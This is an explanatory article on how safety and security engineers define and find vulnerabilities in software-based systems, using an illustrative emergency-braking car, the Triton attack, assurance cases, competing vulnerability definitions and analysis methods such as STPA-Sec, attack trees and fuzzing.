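# Vulnerability concepts in the safety assurance of software-based systems

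## Safety, security and assurance cases: the basic ideas

Software controls car brakes, medical infusion pumps, railway signals and the emergency shutdown of chemical plants. Before such a system goes into use, its developers usually have to show that it is acceptably safe, and a regulator or independent assessor has to judge whether they have done so. Engineers call this work safety assurance. It includes searching for vulnerabilities, the weaknesses through which someone or something can make a system fail or do harm. Published definitions of the word differ because security engineers normally have an attacker in mind and safety engineers often do not, but the two professions share most of the underlying vocabulary.

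A hypothetical car with automatic emergency braking illustrates these ideas. A forward-facing camera sends images to a pedestrian detector, a program that its developers trained on example images to report where people are. A conventional brake controller, which programmers wrote as explicit rules, uses these reports to determine whether a collision is imminent and, if so, applies the brakes. The manufacturer can replace the software of both the detector and the controller wirelessly. The driver still drives, and the system brakes only at the last moment.

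*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a system similar to the one in this car. SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system for pedestrians that has a radar as well as a camera and a learned detector. It runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

### From fault to failure

The usual terms come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. The paper first separates the system from its environment, which includes people, other machines and the physical world. The system's service is what it does, as its users perceive it. A failure is an event in which the service departs from what the system is supposed to do. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error.

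Suppose a programmer wrote a rule that removes every object with a speed of zero from a brake controller's list of obstacles, so that the car would ignore signposts and parked cars. That rule is a fault, and it stays dormant as long as all the pedestrians the car meets are walking. When a pedestrian stops in the middle of the road, the controller deletes her from the list. The list is now wrong, which is an error, but the error is not yet visible outside the controller. If she walks on in time, the controller adds her again and the error disappears without consequences, as many errors do. If she stays where she is, the car does not brake, which is a failure.

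The same chain repeats at every level of a system. A detector that misses a pedestrian has failed. For the brake controller, which depends on the detector's reports, the missing report is an external fault. The controller then calculates correctly from wrong data, and the car as a whole fails. Whether an event counts as a fault or a failure therefore depends on where the analyst draws the system boundary.

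Software faults differ from the wear and breakage that much of reliability engineering was developed to handle. A worn brake disc fails at a more or less random moment and a mechanic can replace it with an identical new one, but a new copy of a faulty program contains the same fault. Failures caused by software faults are systematic, which means that only a change to the design removes their cause, according to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), which draws on the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262. These failures can still look random. Avižienis and colleagues note that most of the faults left in large programs become active only under rare combinations of internal state and external requests, which makes them very hard to reproduce.

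Faults can be in data or in the specification as well as in code. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) describes how, on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a flawed configuration file that brought down 8.5 million Windows computers. The file was data, and the company had validated its last code release months earlier. The specification, the document that describes what the system should do, can also contain a fault. Avižienis and colleagues measure failure against the function people intended, so a car can comply with its whole specification and still fail. People may recognise such a failure only after it has happened, and they may disagree about whether it was one.

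In this vocabulary, an attack is a malicious fault from outside the system. It usually succeeds only if the system already contains an internal fault that it can exploit. Security engineers commonly use "threat" to mean a person, event or condition that could exploit or trigger a vulnerability. For the car, a thief with a laptop is a threat, and so is low winter sun shining into the camera.

### From hazard to accident

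Not every failure hurts someone, so safety engineers also distinguish hazards from accidents. A hazard is a system state that can lead to an accident under some conditions in the environment. A car that has lost the ability to brake for pedestrians is in a hazardous state even on an empty motorway. An accident happens only if someone is in the road and the driver reacts too late.

The illustrative car has two main hazards: it may not brake for a pedestrian, or it may brake without cause. Borg and colleagues identified the same two hazards for SMIRK in a workshop. They judged a missed pedestrian to be the more severe hazard, with a high risk of death, but controllable, since the driver can still brake. Braking without cause, which they call ghost braking, can also kill, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. A designer cannot simply reduce one hazard by accepting more of the other.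 If the detector reports every doubtful shape as a person, it will overlook fewer people, but the car will brake hard for more traffic cones.

### Safety and security

*Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) gives the usual distinction that safety is about protecting the environment from the system, while security is about protecting the system from its environment. For a car, a safety engineer starts from harm outside it, such as an injured pedestrian, and works back to what the car might do to cause it. A security engineer starts from something inside the car that is worth protecting, such as the brake software or the keys that authorise an update, and asks who could gain access to it.

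Safety and security also developed under different assumptions about the world. Safety analysis traditionally deals with an environment that may be harsh but is not malicious, where parts wear out, operators make mistakes and the weather turns bad. Two independent protections seldom fail together by chance, so engineers combine them. An attacker, however, can disable both on purpose and choose when to do it. For a long time many engineers thought they could ignore this problem because safety systems ran on special hardware with no connection to other networks, a separation known as an air gap. Bloomfield and colleagues say the air gap is often a myth, since safety systems now use the same commodity computers and network equipment as other systems. The illustrative car has no air gap because it accepts new software by radio.

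According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the hazards in a safety analysis stay the same when an attacker is considered. For example, somebody who installs altered brake software can make a car fail to brake or brake without cause, but both hazards were already on the list. However, analysts may have to revise their judgement of how likely a hazard is to end in an accident, and with it any part of the analysis that relied on barriers being independent.

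### The Triton attack

The best-known demonstration took place in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. Plants of this kind have a safety instrumented system, which shuts the process down safely when conditions become dangerous. Its controllers are separate from those that run the process, and are among the industrial computers most carefully engineered against accidental faults. They have duplicate processors, test themselves continually and fail in predictable ways.

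The most direct public account is the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), a notice to industry. Intruders got into the plant's ordinary networks and moved from there to the safety system, which used Triconex controllers made by Schneider Electric. In June and August 2017 they attacked these controllers with malware now known as Triton, which changed the firmware (the controller's built-in software) in working memory and gave the intruders remote control. According to Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric*, a trade-press report that includes the manufacturer's account, the attack used a previously unknown flaw in the product.

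The malware had bugs. Several controllers detected an anomaly and the plant shut itself down, as it should. Investigators examining the shutdown then found the malware and traces of the intruders. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* reports two automatic emergency shutdowns and the prosecutors' view that the aim was to stop the safety system from working while it appeared normal. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute and has charged one of its programmers. The charges are allegations, and the department's account reports no court ruling on them.

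Triton also shows why engineers distinguish hazards from accidents. ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017) points out that a safety system does not run the process, so disabling it will not disrupt a process that is running normally. Physical harm requires something else to go wrong while the safety system is disabled, and a capable attacker could cause that too. Until then, the plant runs normally without its last protection, and its operators may have no sign that it is gone.

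The incident shows that a protection system cannot be trusted merely because its purpose is protection, although one incident is not enough to estimate how often such attacks will succeed. Worryingly, the discovery depended on the attackers' own programming mistakes. Schneider Electric released a corrected version in June 2018, but in March 2022 the FBI was still warning that plants were using older, vulnerable versions.

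### The assurance case

The developers of a safety-related system will have many test reports, analyses and design reviews, but they also have to explain why this evidence is sufficient. For a long time, they relied on compliance with a standard. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) gives the example of DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, which list 71 objectives for the most critical programs but contain no explicit rationale for why meeting them is sufficient. An assurance case supplies that rationale. Rushby defines it as a claim about the system, evidence, and a structured argument that the evidence is sufficient to establish the claim.

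When the property at issue is safety, the document is a safety case. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, expect its evidence to support a sound and persuasive argument that the system is safe enough for one particular use in one particular setting. A very small piece of one for the illustrative car, with invented figures, could look like this:

- Claim: the brake controller starts full braking within 0.2 seconds of detecting an imminent collision.
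- Argument: the timing analysis covers every path through the program, and measurements on the car's own processor confirm the execution times it assumes.
- Evidence: the timing analysis of the current software release, and the log of 10,000 measured braking commands.

An assessor can accept both documents as accurate and still reject the claim, for example because the measurements were taken on a processor running no other tasks. A stated reason for doubt like this is called a defeater. The middle line gives the assessor a specific statement to challenge. In a real case, the argument has many levels, and each claim is supported by evidence, smaller claims or both.

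The case is not a proof, however large it becomes. Nobody can list all the circumstances a car will meet, so at least some steps only make their conclusion likely. Rushby calls these steps inductive, as opposed to the deductive steps of logic. A second limit is that, as Bishop and colleagues observe, a component on its own is neither safe nor unsafe. How the 0.2 seconds affect safety depends on the car's speed, the distance at which the detector finds people and the hazards of the whole vehicle.

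Engineers usually draw assurance cases as diagrams, in one of two notations. Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE) comes from the British consultancy Adelard, and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) from the University of York. The diagrams differ mainly in the shapes of the boxes and the direction of the arrows. Rushby finds a larger difference in emphasis, because people who use CAE tend to write out at length why a step holds, while people who use GSN rely more on the structure of the diagram to present the argument.

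### Learned components

The small case above is possible because the brake controller has a written specification and an analyst can follow every path through its code. Neither is true of the pedestrian detector, which is a learned component. Its developers choose a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, collect images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and run a procedure that adjusts the values until the outputs match the marks well enough. Nobody could write a complete rule for what a pedestrian looks like in terms of pixels, so the marked images stand in for the missing specification, although they cover only a tiny fraction of what the camera will see. In SMIRK, Borg and colleagues could require the vehicle to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. For the detector, this requirement became a set of statistical targets,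 including 93% accuracy within 80 metres and no more than 7% missed detections within 50 metres. A detector can meet these targets and still overlook a particular person, and there will be no faulty line of code for a reviewer to find.

Shaw argues that conventional software also depends on much knowledge that never gets into a specification, and exhaustive testing was always impractical for all but the smallest programs. But an engineer can at least partly work out how written code will behave by reading it. According to *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), learned models typically have no theory that guarantees their behaviour, and very small changes in the input can change the output drastically. Shaw, who writes mainly about generative AI, concludes that a statistical foundation supports only probabilistic assurances, and this applies to the detector too.

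The older safety standards were not designed for this. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, but a detector that overlooks a man in a dark coat at dusk may be working exactly as its developers built it. A second road-vehicle standard, ISO 21448, covers such limits, which engineers call functional insufficiencies, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) specifically addresses the inadequate outputs of AI components. ISO 21448 includes misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee but, as Borg and colleagues point out, explicitly excludes deliberate attacks. If the man wears a pattern designed to hide him from the detector, the car is in the same hazardous state, but its manufacturer has to look for guidance outside ISO 21448.

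## Deciding what counts as a vulnerability

When a manufacturer reports no known vulnerabilities in its brake controller, it may mean that it knows of no way for an attacker to interfere with the software, or that it knows of nothing in the software that could hurt anyone. The rule that deletes stationary objects from the controller's list of obstacles is compatible with the first meaning but contradicts the second. An assessor therefore has to find out which definition the manufacturer used.

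### Five definitions

Avižienis and colleagues define a vulnerability as an internal fault that enables an external fault to harm the system. The external fault can be an attack, a power surge or a burst of cosmic rays. Avižienis and colleagues compare an intruder to a physical disturbance that "exploits" a lack of shielding. The internal fault may be deliberate, as when designers leave out a protection because it costs too much or makes the system awkward to use.

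The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University helps people who discover vulnerabilities work with the companies that have to fix them. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability* defines a vulnerability as any set of conditions or behaviours that makes it possible to violate an explicit or implicit security policy, which sets out who may do what with a system. The cause can be a software defect, a setting, a design decision, an unexpected interaction between systems or a change in the environment.

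The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program runs the public catalogue that most security teams use, and gives each entry an identifier. It authorises other organisations, many of them suppliers of the products concerned, to assign the identifiers. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) quote the programme's rules at the time, which did not strictly define a vulnerability. If a product's owner considered something a vulnerability, everyone else had to accept it, and the rules left most other decisions to the assigning organisation's discretion.

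The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability in two parts. The first describes an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, with a negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second repeats CERT/CC's policy definition. The rules still leave a lot to judgement. When a supplier declares a vulnerability, assigning organisations "should" agree, which under the rules is a recommendation and no longer an obligation. If they cannot reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort, they should assign an identifier anyway, so that people can at least discuss the issue under a common name.

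ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles* (2021), is the main cybersecurity standard for cars. It defines a weakness very broadly, as a defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour. A missing requirement and inadequate user training are both weaknesses. A vulnerability is a weakness that can be exploited as part of an attack path, which is a set of deliberate actions.

The widest definition is in ISO/IEC 24772-1, *Programming languages* (ISO/IEC, 2024), a catalogue for programmers. It defines an application vulnerability as a security vulnerability, a safety hazard or a defect. The catalogue is for software that has to behave predictably for reasons of safety, security or money, so there was little need to separate vulnerabilities, hazards and defects.

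### Weakness, vulnerability and hazard

Suppose the program that receives wireless updates in the example car does not check the length of incoming messages, so an overlong message overwrites part of the program's memory (a buffer overflow). The missing check is a weakness of a very common type, which has its own entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of weakness types. It is also a vulnerability, because anyone within radio range can send the car a message. If an intruder uses it to install altered brake software, the car may no longer brake for pedestrians, which is a hazard.

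Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and hazards can occur separately. A weakness that nobody can reach is not a vulnerability under most definitions, although Spring and colleagues note that the CWE specification is unclear about code that can never run. Many vulnerabilities, such as one that reveals the driver's choice of music, lead to no hazard. The stationary-object rule leads to a hazard without an attacker.

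The meaning of "hazard" varies between documents. ISO/IEC defines a safety hazard as a potential source of damage or injury, so a faulty line of code in a car could be one. A safety engineer who uses "hazard" to mean a state of the whole car would call the same line a cause of the hazard.

### Attackers and accidents

Of the five definitions, only the one in ISO/SAE explicitly depends on deliberate action. The policy definition does not mention an attacker, but CERT/CC then describes a vulnerability as a feature that lets an attacker do things that would otherwise be impossible. The same page lists three definitions from the US standards institute NIST. One covers weaknesses that a threat source can exploit or trigger, and another covers only those it can exploit. Including "trigger" extends the definition to accidents, such as a roadside radio mast causing a failure in a badly shielded cable.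 ISO/IEC's definition of a security vulnerability also includes "exploited or triggered".

Attacks are worth keeping separate from accidental causes because the frequencies that safety engineers rely on are of little use for predicting deliberate misuse. An attacker may need only an afternoon to produce a combination of inputs that would occur by chance once in a million years. Security teams also need to know the attacker's goals and resources, which don't apply to accidental causes such as power surges.

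A designer often cannot know whether a harmful event will be deliberate, and investigators may not be able to tell even afterwards. The remedy is also often the same. A car's brake controller that rejects corrupted messages will do so whether a radio mast or a saboteur corrupted them. Anyone judging the safety of the whole car therefore needs to list flaws that can cause harm by accident as well as those that need an attacker, and can record which are which.

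### Policies and intentions

The advantage of a definition based on policy is that it can distinguish a flaw from a feature. A car is supposed to accept new brake software from its manufacturer and refuse it from a stranger. The action is the same in both cases, and only a rule about who may perform it makes one a violation. Few manufacturers would write down that strangers must not replace the brake software, which is why CERT/CC includes implicit policies in its definition.

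One drawback of an unwritten security policy is that people can disagree about what it allows. An owner who modifies her car's software may consider this her right, while the manufacturer considers it an intrusion. A second drawback, for safety, is that security policies normally concern access and permission, but a car can fail to detect a standing pedestrian without giving anyone access to anything.

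Avižienis and colleagues avoid this by judging behaviour against the intended function. ISO/SAE only requires that the behaviour be undesirable. More flaws count as vulnerabilities under these tests, but someone has to decide what the intended function was and for whom the behaviour is undesirable.

### The component and its environment

A buffer overflow seems to be in the code, and a programmer can point to the line. Other vulnerabilities are harder to locate. A car's update program that was acceptable on a closed factory network may be dangerous once the car can receive messages from anyone, even though its code has not changed.

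ISO/IEC gives an example in which a property and its opposite are both vulnerabilities. Some programming languages have garbage collection, which automatically reclaims memory that a program no longer needs. Garbage collection can interrupt the program at unpredictable moments, and in a brake controller a late command can be as bad as no command. In a language without it, programmers have to release memory themselves, and if they do so too early, the program goes on using memory that now holds something else. Which of the two is worse depends on what the program is for.

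Definitions differ in where they locate a vulnerability. Avižienis and colleagues put it inside the system, so what counts as a vulnerability depends on where the system boundary is drawn. ISO/SAE adapted its definition from a general information security standard, in which the weakness belonged to "an asset or control", but deleted those words. The CVE Program needs a product to attach an identifier to, but its rules allow a new vulnerability to arise without any change to the product, for example when faster computers make an old encryption method breakable.

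### Starting from hazardous states

STPA-Sec reverses the order of work. It is a security extension of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of hazard analysis which assumes, as Leveson explains in *STPA Handbook*, that accidents can also come from unsafe interactions between components none of which has failed. An analyst using STPA-Sec does not begin with a list of flaws or of likely attackers. For the illustrative car, the analysis would go roughly as follows:

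1. The analysts agree on the losses they want to prevent, such as the death or injury of a road user.
2. They identify the states of the car that could lead to these losses, including a car that does not brake for a pedestrian and a car that brakes without cause.
3. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with the commands going down and the feedback coming up. It includes the driver, the brake controller, the brakes and the manufacturer's update service.
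4. For every command, they consider how it could be dangerous: if it is missing when needed, if it comes when it should not, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon.
5. They work out what could bring each dangerous command about, and only now do they add deliberate actions to the accidental ones.

In this approach, a vulnerability is a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss, so it is almost the same as a hazard. The stationary-object rule and an intruder who sends the controller false reports appear at the same point in the analysis, because in both cases the controller's record of the road is wrong and it fails to send a necessary braking command. Supporters of the method argue that there are far fewer such states than possible threats, and that controlling them also protects against unforeseen attackers, including insiders.

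An engineer can object that a dangerous state does not identify which version of the software needs repair. To correct the update program, she needs to know that a length check is missing, and a diagram of commands and feedback will not show her that. The analysis is also limited by the choice of losses. If the analysts list only injuries, they may not consider the theft of the keys that authorise updates until somebody uses the keys. They can also easily miss flaws in parts of the car that seem unimportant. ISO/IEC warns that a weakness in a non-critical program can give an attacker a route to critical programs on the same computer, but the analysts may have left a non-critical program such as the music player out of the diagram.

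Supporters of STPA reply that the analysis covers specific flaws in its last step, as causes, and that it is meant to guide conventional security work, not replace it. They concede that nobody can prove the resulting list complete, which is also true of lists of flaws. STPA's developers report that it finds the accident scenarios that older methods find, and others in which nothing has failed. That is a good reason to use it for hazards, but not evidence that an analyst would find a buffer overflow with it. STPA is most useful to an assessor for judging which flaws matter to safety, but somebody still has to go through the code to find them.

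### Instances, products and categories

People who share a definition can still disagree about how many vulnerabilities there are. Suppose 40,000 cars run the update program with the missing length check. A workshop chain that has to visit each car may count 40,000 vulnerabilities, while the programmer who corrects the code counts one. A lecturer on secure programming sees one more example of a buffer overflow.

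Spring and colleagues order these three views from specific to broad. The most specific is the instance, a particular computer that runs a vulnerable product. The next is the vulnerability in the product, usually in certain versions of it, and CVE identifiers normally apply at this level. The broadest is the category, such as an entry in the CWE list.

Their second scale is independent of the first and describes how abstract the vulnerable thing is:

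- A configuration vulnerability comes from the way someone has set up a particular system. Spring and colleagues give the example of a Linux computer on which an administrator has accidentally allowed every user to alter the system's basic programs. The software itself is sound.
- An implementation vulnerability is in the program as its developers distribute it, like the missing length check.
- A protocol vulnerability is in the agreed procedure by which devices exchange messages. Every product that follows the procedure inherits it, however well its programmers have worked.
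- An algorithm vulnerability is in the underlying mathematical method. The standard example is MD5, a method of computing a short fingerprint of a file, for which attackers learned to construct two different files with the same fingerprint.

The level of a flaw largely determines who can fix it. A mechanic can correct a setting and a manufacturer can correct its own program, but correcting a faulty protocol falls to the body that designed it. The CVE Program assigns a single identifier to a protocol if there is no secure way to use it. Otherwise, it assigns a separate identifier to each product that uses the protocol insecurely.

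According to Spring and colleagues, when US federal rules require agencies to repair all "known" vulnerabilities, "known" usually means listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only entries with a CVE identifier. Wrongly set file permissions, for example, do not normally receive one. The current CVE rules also advise against assigning identifiers to vulnerabilities in products that were never publicly available. A search of the database for a controller that a company built for a single plant will therefore probably find nothing, even if the controller has serious flaws.

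### Five flaws in the illustrative car

The table applies the five definitions to five invented flaws in the car's conventional parts. Some classifications are open to dispute, particularly those that depend on an unwritten policy.

| Flaw | Avižienis and colleagues | CERT/CC | CVE Program | ISO/SAE | ISO/IEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The update program does not check the length of incoming messages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
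| A mechanic turns off the check on the origin of updates, using a documented service mode, and forgets to turn it on again | Yes | Yes | No: a documented change by an authorised user | Yes | Yes |
| The cable from the detector to the brake controller has no shielding, so a strong transmitter can corrupt the messages | Yes | Only if the policy covers interference | Normally no, unless the manufacturer claims protection against it | Yes, if someone could do it deliberately | Outside its scope, which is software |
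| The brake controller deletes stationary objects from its list | No: a fault, but ordinary use activates it | No | No | A weakness | Yes: a safety hazard |
| An old routine that can never run lacks a length check | No: nothing outside can activate it | No | No | At most a weakness | Yes: a defect |

Only the first flaw is a vulnerability under all five definitions. The second may be just as dangerous for the affected car, since a stranger could install software on it, but it would not appear in the public catalogue. For the third, the CVE Program's rules advise against counting physical attacks unless the product has a feature, claim or policy meant to resist them. As a result, a manufacturer that promises no protection against interference has fewer flaws of this kind counted as vulnerabilities than one whose promised protection falls short.

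The last two rows are the most important for safety. Four of the five definitions treat a flaw that can kill a pedestrian much like one that cannot have any effect, because an attacker can exploit neither. The ISO/IEC definition also groups the two together, but calls both vulnerabilities. None of these labels measures how dangerous a flaw is, so an assessor has to determine that separately.

Whether a piece of code counts as a vulnerability can also change while the code stays the same. Suppose a researcher finds a way to send the brake controller false reports in which walking pedestrians have a speed of zero. The controller then deletes the pedestrians as stationary objects. The stationary-object rule is now part of an attack path, so it is a vulnerability under the ISO/SAE definition. It is also a vulnerability under the definition of Avižienis and colleagues, because the false report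 is an external fault.

### Choosing and recording a definition

The choice of definition depends on the claim that the assessor has to judge. If the claim is that a car is acceptably safe, the assessor needs a definition that includes accidents and ordinary use, so one that requires an attacker is too narrow. The ISO/SAE definition is adequate for a claim that the car is protected against tampering, and suppliers in the car industry already use it. If an assurance case argues about vulnerabilities one by one, that argument leaves out any problem that the chosen definition doesn't count as a vulnerability.

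A safety case that names a standard should also state what it assumes about the system's environment. Bloomfield and colleagues observe that safety cases often leave this environment implicit, which they consider inadequate once security matters. They want the case to describe the attackers it assumes, their resources, and any protection outside the system that it relies on. Some organisations that assign CVE identifiers publish similar decisions about what they cover. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which supports a programming language, places functions that developers have marked as internal outside the security boundary it supports, so users who call them directly can know that this use is not covered.

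For the illustrative car, the record could be as short as this:

- Definition: any weakness through which the emergency braking can fail to brake for a pedestrian or brake without cause, with or without an attacker.
- Boundary: the camera, the detector, the brake controller, the update program and the cables between them. The manufacturer's update server is outside, and the case assumes that it is secure.
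- Threats considered: interference, wrong settings, mistakes by mechanics, and attackers within radio range. Attackers who can dismantle the car are excluded.
- Unit of counting: one entry for each flaw that a separate correction would remove, with a list of affected versions.

A reviewer can dispute each line. For instance, the assumption about the server is a large one, because an intruder there could alter every car at once.

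Without a shared record, teams can misunderstand each other for a long time before they notice. In *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434*, Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues (2023) drew on their own work in industry projects and on discussions with practitioners in at least seven automotive companies. They found no fault with the standard's definitions of weakness and vulnerability, but the standard uses several related terms differently from the way they are normally used in computer security. "Triage", for example, usually means dealing with the worst cases first, but in the standard it only means deciding which information is relevant. If a supplier says it has completed triage, a manufacturer's security team may expect a ranked list and receive an unranked one. Grimm and colleagues also report that companies struggle to keep their risk analyses consistent with their suppliers', partly because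 the two sides share as little information as possible.

When two teams use the word "vulnerability" differently, a hazard can go unaddressed. Suppose a supplier that follows ISO/SAE examines the stationary-object rule, finds no attack path and truthfully reports that there are no open vulnerabilities. The manufacturer's safety team uses the word for anything that could cause a hazard, so it takes the report to mean that the rule is safe. Neither team has made a mistake by its own standards, but the car still does not brake for a pedestrian who has stopped in the road. When a security team instead receives every defect as a vulnerability, the main harm is wasted effort, because the team may spend its time on routines that can never run.

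In Grimm and colleagues' proposed process, a team may close a case after judging that a weakness is not a vulnerability. That is reasonable for security, but the safety engineers should see the weakness before the team closes the case. The simplest arrangement is a shared list of weaknesses with two separate decisions for each entry, each with a written reason: whether an attacker could use the weakness, and whether it could contribute to a hazard. When somebody discovers the trick with the false speed reports, the security team can reopen the entry for the stationary-object rule and see at once which reason no longer holds.

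## Finding vulnerabilities in the software of a safety-related system

Engineers have to build the shared list of weaknesses in two ways. They look for possible causes of each hazard, and they search the design and code for flaws whose effects they may not yet know. Both are needed because a search from hazards alone can miss a flaw such as the missing length check, and a programmer who finds that flaw may not know that it can stop a car from braking.

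### Working back from a hazard

Take the hazard that the illustrative car does not brake for a pedestrian. Safety engineers can begin with a guideword review, a method from the chemical industry. A small group picks one flow of information in the design and applies a fixed list of words to it, such as "no", "late" and "wrong". For each word, the group asks what could cause this deviation and what would happen next. To cover attacks, it also asks how somebody could cause the deviation on purpose. Part of the record for the detector's reports to the brake controller could look like this:

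| Guideword | Deviation | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The controller receives no reports | A connector works loose | An intruder makes the detector's computer restart again and again |
| Late | A report arrives too late to brake | The detector's processor is overloaded | An intruder floods the car's internal network with messages |
| Wrong | A walking pedestrian has a speed of zero | A strong transmitter corrupts the message | An intruder sends a forged report |
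| Repeated | The controller receives an old report again | A program fails to clear its memory | An intruder records reports of an empty road and replays them |

The extra question can change the remedy. Numbering the reports is enough to reveal an accidental repetition, but an intruder can change the number, so the controller also needs a cryptographic check that the detector sent this report with this number. The method's main limit is that it examines one deviation at a time, so it tends to miss accidents caused by two deviations together. If every row in a long record has a single cause, the group probably did not look for combinations.

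An attack tree starts from something an attacker might want and breaks it down into the steps needed to get there:

- Goal: stop the car from braking for a pedestrian
  - Install altered brake software, by either of these means:
    - exploit the missing length check in the update program
    - steal the key with which the manufacturer signs its updates
  - Send the controller false reports, which requires both of these steps:
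    - get access to the car's internal network
    - learn the format of the reports

The manufacturer can block the false reports by preventing one of the two steps, because the attacker needs both. To keep altered software out, it has to deal with the length check and also protect the key, because the attacker can use either. An attack tree contains only the attacks its authors thought of, so it can look complete when attacks are missing. Manufacturers usually discover the gaps when a tester hired to break into the car succeeds by a route that is not in the tree.

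STPA-Sec, which treats a vulnerability as a dangerous state of the whole system, leads analysts to ask other questions. They list what the controller's information must indicate before it sends a braking command: that a person is in the way, that a collision is imminent and that the driver has not taken over. Suppose the driver can override the system by pressing the accelerator hard. The analysts then ask where the controller gets its information about the pedal and how that information could be wrong. A forged pedal signal would suppress the braking even if the detector, the controller and the brakes all worked correctly. The analysts then derive a requirement, for example that the pedal signal must travel over a wire that no other computer in the car can write to.

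The analysis covers only the connections in the diagram of commands and feedback, so an assessor should compare the diagram with the car's actual network configuration.

### Joint and separate analysis

All three methods can cover accidents and attacks in one model. Some engineers also attach attack trees to fault trees, which trace a failure back to combinations of component failures. Combining the analyses makes conflicts between safety and security requirements visible early. For example, a cryptographic check on every report keeps out forgeries but takes time, and to meet its safety case, the car must reach full braking within 0.2 seconds. If the same people look at both requirements, they are likely to notice the conflict before anyone builds the check.

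Joint analysis also has drawbacks. Engineers evaluate a fault tree by multiplying the probabilities of independent failures, so attacks do not fit into the calculation. The schedules also differ, because a security team may learn of a new flaw after a release, when the safety team may have finished its analysis months before that release.

Johnson (2020), in *Assuring Safety and Security*, proposes keeping safety and security as separate disciplines whose teams exchange specified information at fixed synchronisation points. In the technical part of her Safety-Security Assurance Framework, the two teams first agree on goals, vocabulary and synchronisation points. They then model how each side works and what it argues, link the related documents, and update the model when something changes. For the car, the teams could synchronise whenever the security team proposes a protection that delays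 a braking command.

The weakness of this arrangement is that someone has to foresee what the other team will need to know. Johnson applied the framework to an insulin pump, among other cases, and her partial evaluation found "some utility" in linking the two disciplines and in revealing organisational gaps. This modest result does not establish that separate analysis finds more than joint analysis. A sensible compromise is for both teams to review hazards together, because the review needs both kinds of knowledge, and for specialists to search the code and report at agreed points.

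### Examining the code and the design

Static analysis tools examine a program without running it. In the update program, such a tool would trace an incoming message from the radio to the place where the program copies it into memory, and report that nothing limits its length on the way. Some tools can prove that a program is free of a certain type of error, but they raise many false alarms because they report every line they cannot prove safe. Others report only likely errors and miss some real ones. Neither kind will flag the stationary-object rule, because it does what its programmer intended. An assessor should also check how the team handled the warnings. If somebody closed 800 of them in one afternoon, they may have dismissed a warning about a real flaw.

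A fuzz tester, or fuzzer, runs the program with millions of random or slightly altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. Suppose a flaw appears only when a four-byte field in a message has one particular value. Random inputs will hit that value about once in 4.3 billion attempts, which takes about 50 days at a thousand attempts a second. Modern fuzzers do better by keeping and varying the inputs that reach new parts of the code, but they can still miss flaws that appear only under rare conditions. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a flaw in the Firefox browser that fuzzers had missed for years and that appears only when a web page has a table with more than 65,535 rows.

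A coverage report shows some of what a fuzzer misses by listing the lines of code that no input has reached. Wrong behaviour that causes no crash is harder to notice. For example, a car's controller that deletes a pedestrian from its list of detected objects carries on running normally. To find that flaw, testers would have to connect the controller to a simulated car and count every run in which the car hits someone as a failure.

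Engineers also have to check whether non-critical programs can disturb critical ones. ISO 26262 calls the absence of such disturbance freedom from interference. If a car's music player and brake controller run on the same computer, the player could overwrite the controller's memory, use up its processor time or block its messages. The engineers list everything the two programs share and examine how each item is protected. Then they make the music player misbehave as badly as possible and measure how long the braking command takes. The most common mistake is leaving a shared resource, such as the processor's cache, off the list. This tends to show up as an occasional late braking command when both programs are busy.

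### Bought-in software

The manufacturer may have written the brake controller itself, but it probably bought the operating system and the programs that handle network messages. Engineers in the medical-device industry call such code software of unknown provenance, meaning that they have no adequate record of how it was developed. The first task is to make an inventory, known as a software bill of materials, that lists the exact version of every component, including the components inside other components. If engineers don't have a component's source code, they can test it from outside, analyse the compiled program, ask the supplier for its records, and put their own checks between it and anything critical.

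The security company Forescout carried out a search of this kind in 2026. *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes how Forescout's researchers examined ten TCP/IP stacks, the components that let devices communicate over a network. Conventional scanners first flagged suspicious code using 32 rules drawn from the team's earlier investigations. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models then examined whether an attacker could reach the code. Finally, the system tried to run the software and trigger the flaw, and researchers stepped in where necessary. Industrial and medical equipment uses the affected software, and Siemens has identified several of its building controllers as vulnerable.

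The search produced 312 separate candidates, of which the researchers confirmed 99 as vulnerabilities, 66 of them previously unknown. The automated analysis took about ten hours and the validation about 80 hours, compared with roughly nine months of manual code analysis in an earlier project that covered some of the same stacks. The models cost at most $2,300. These figures exclude the work of building the system.

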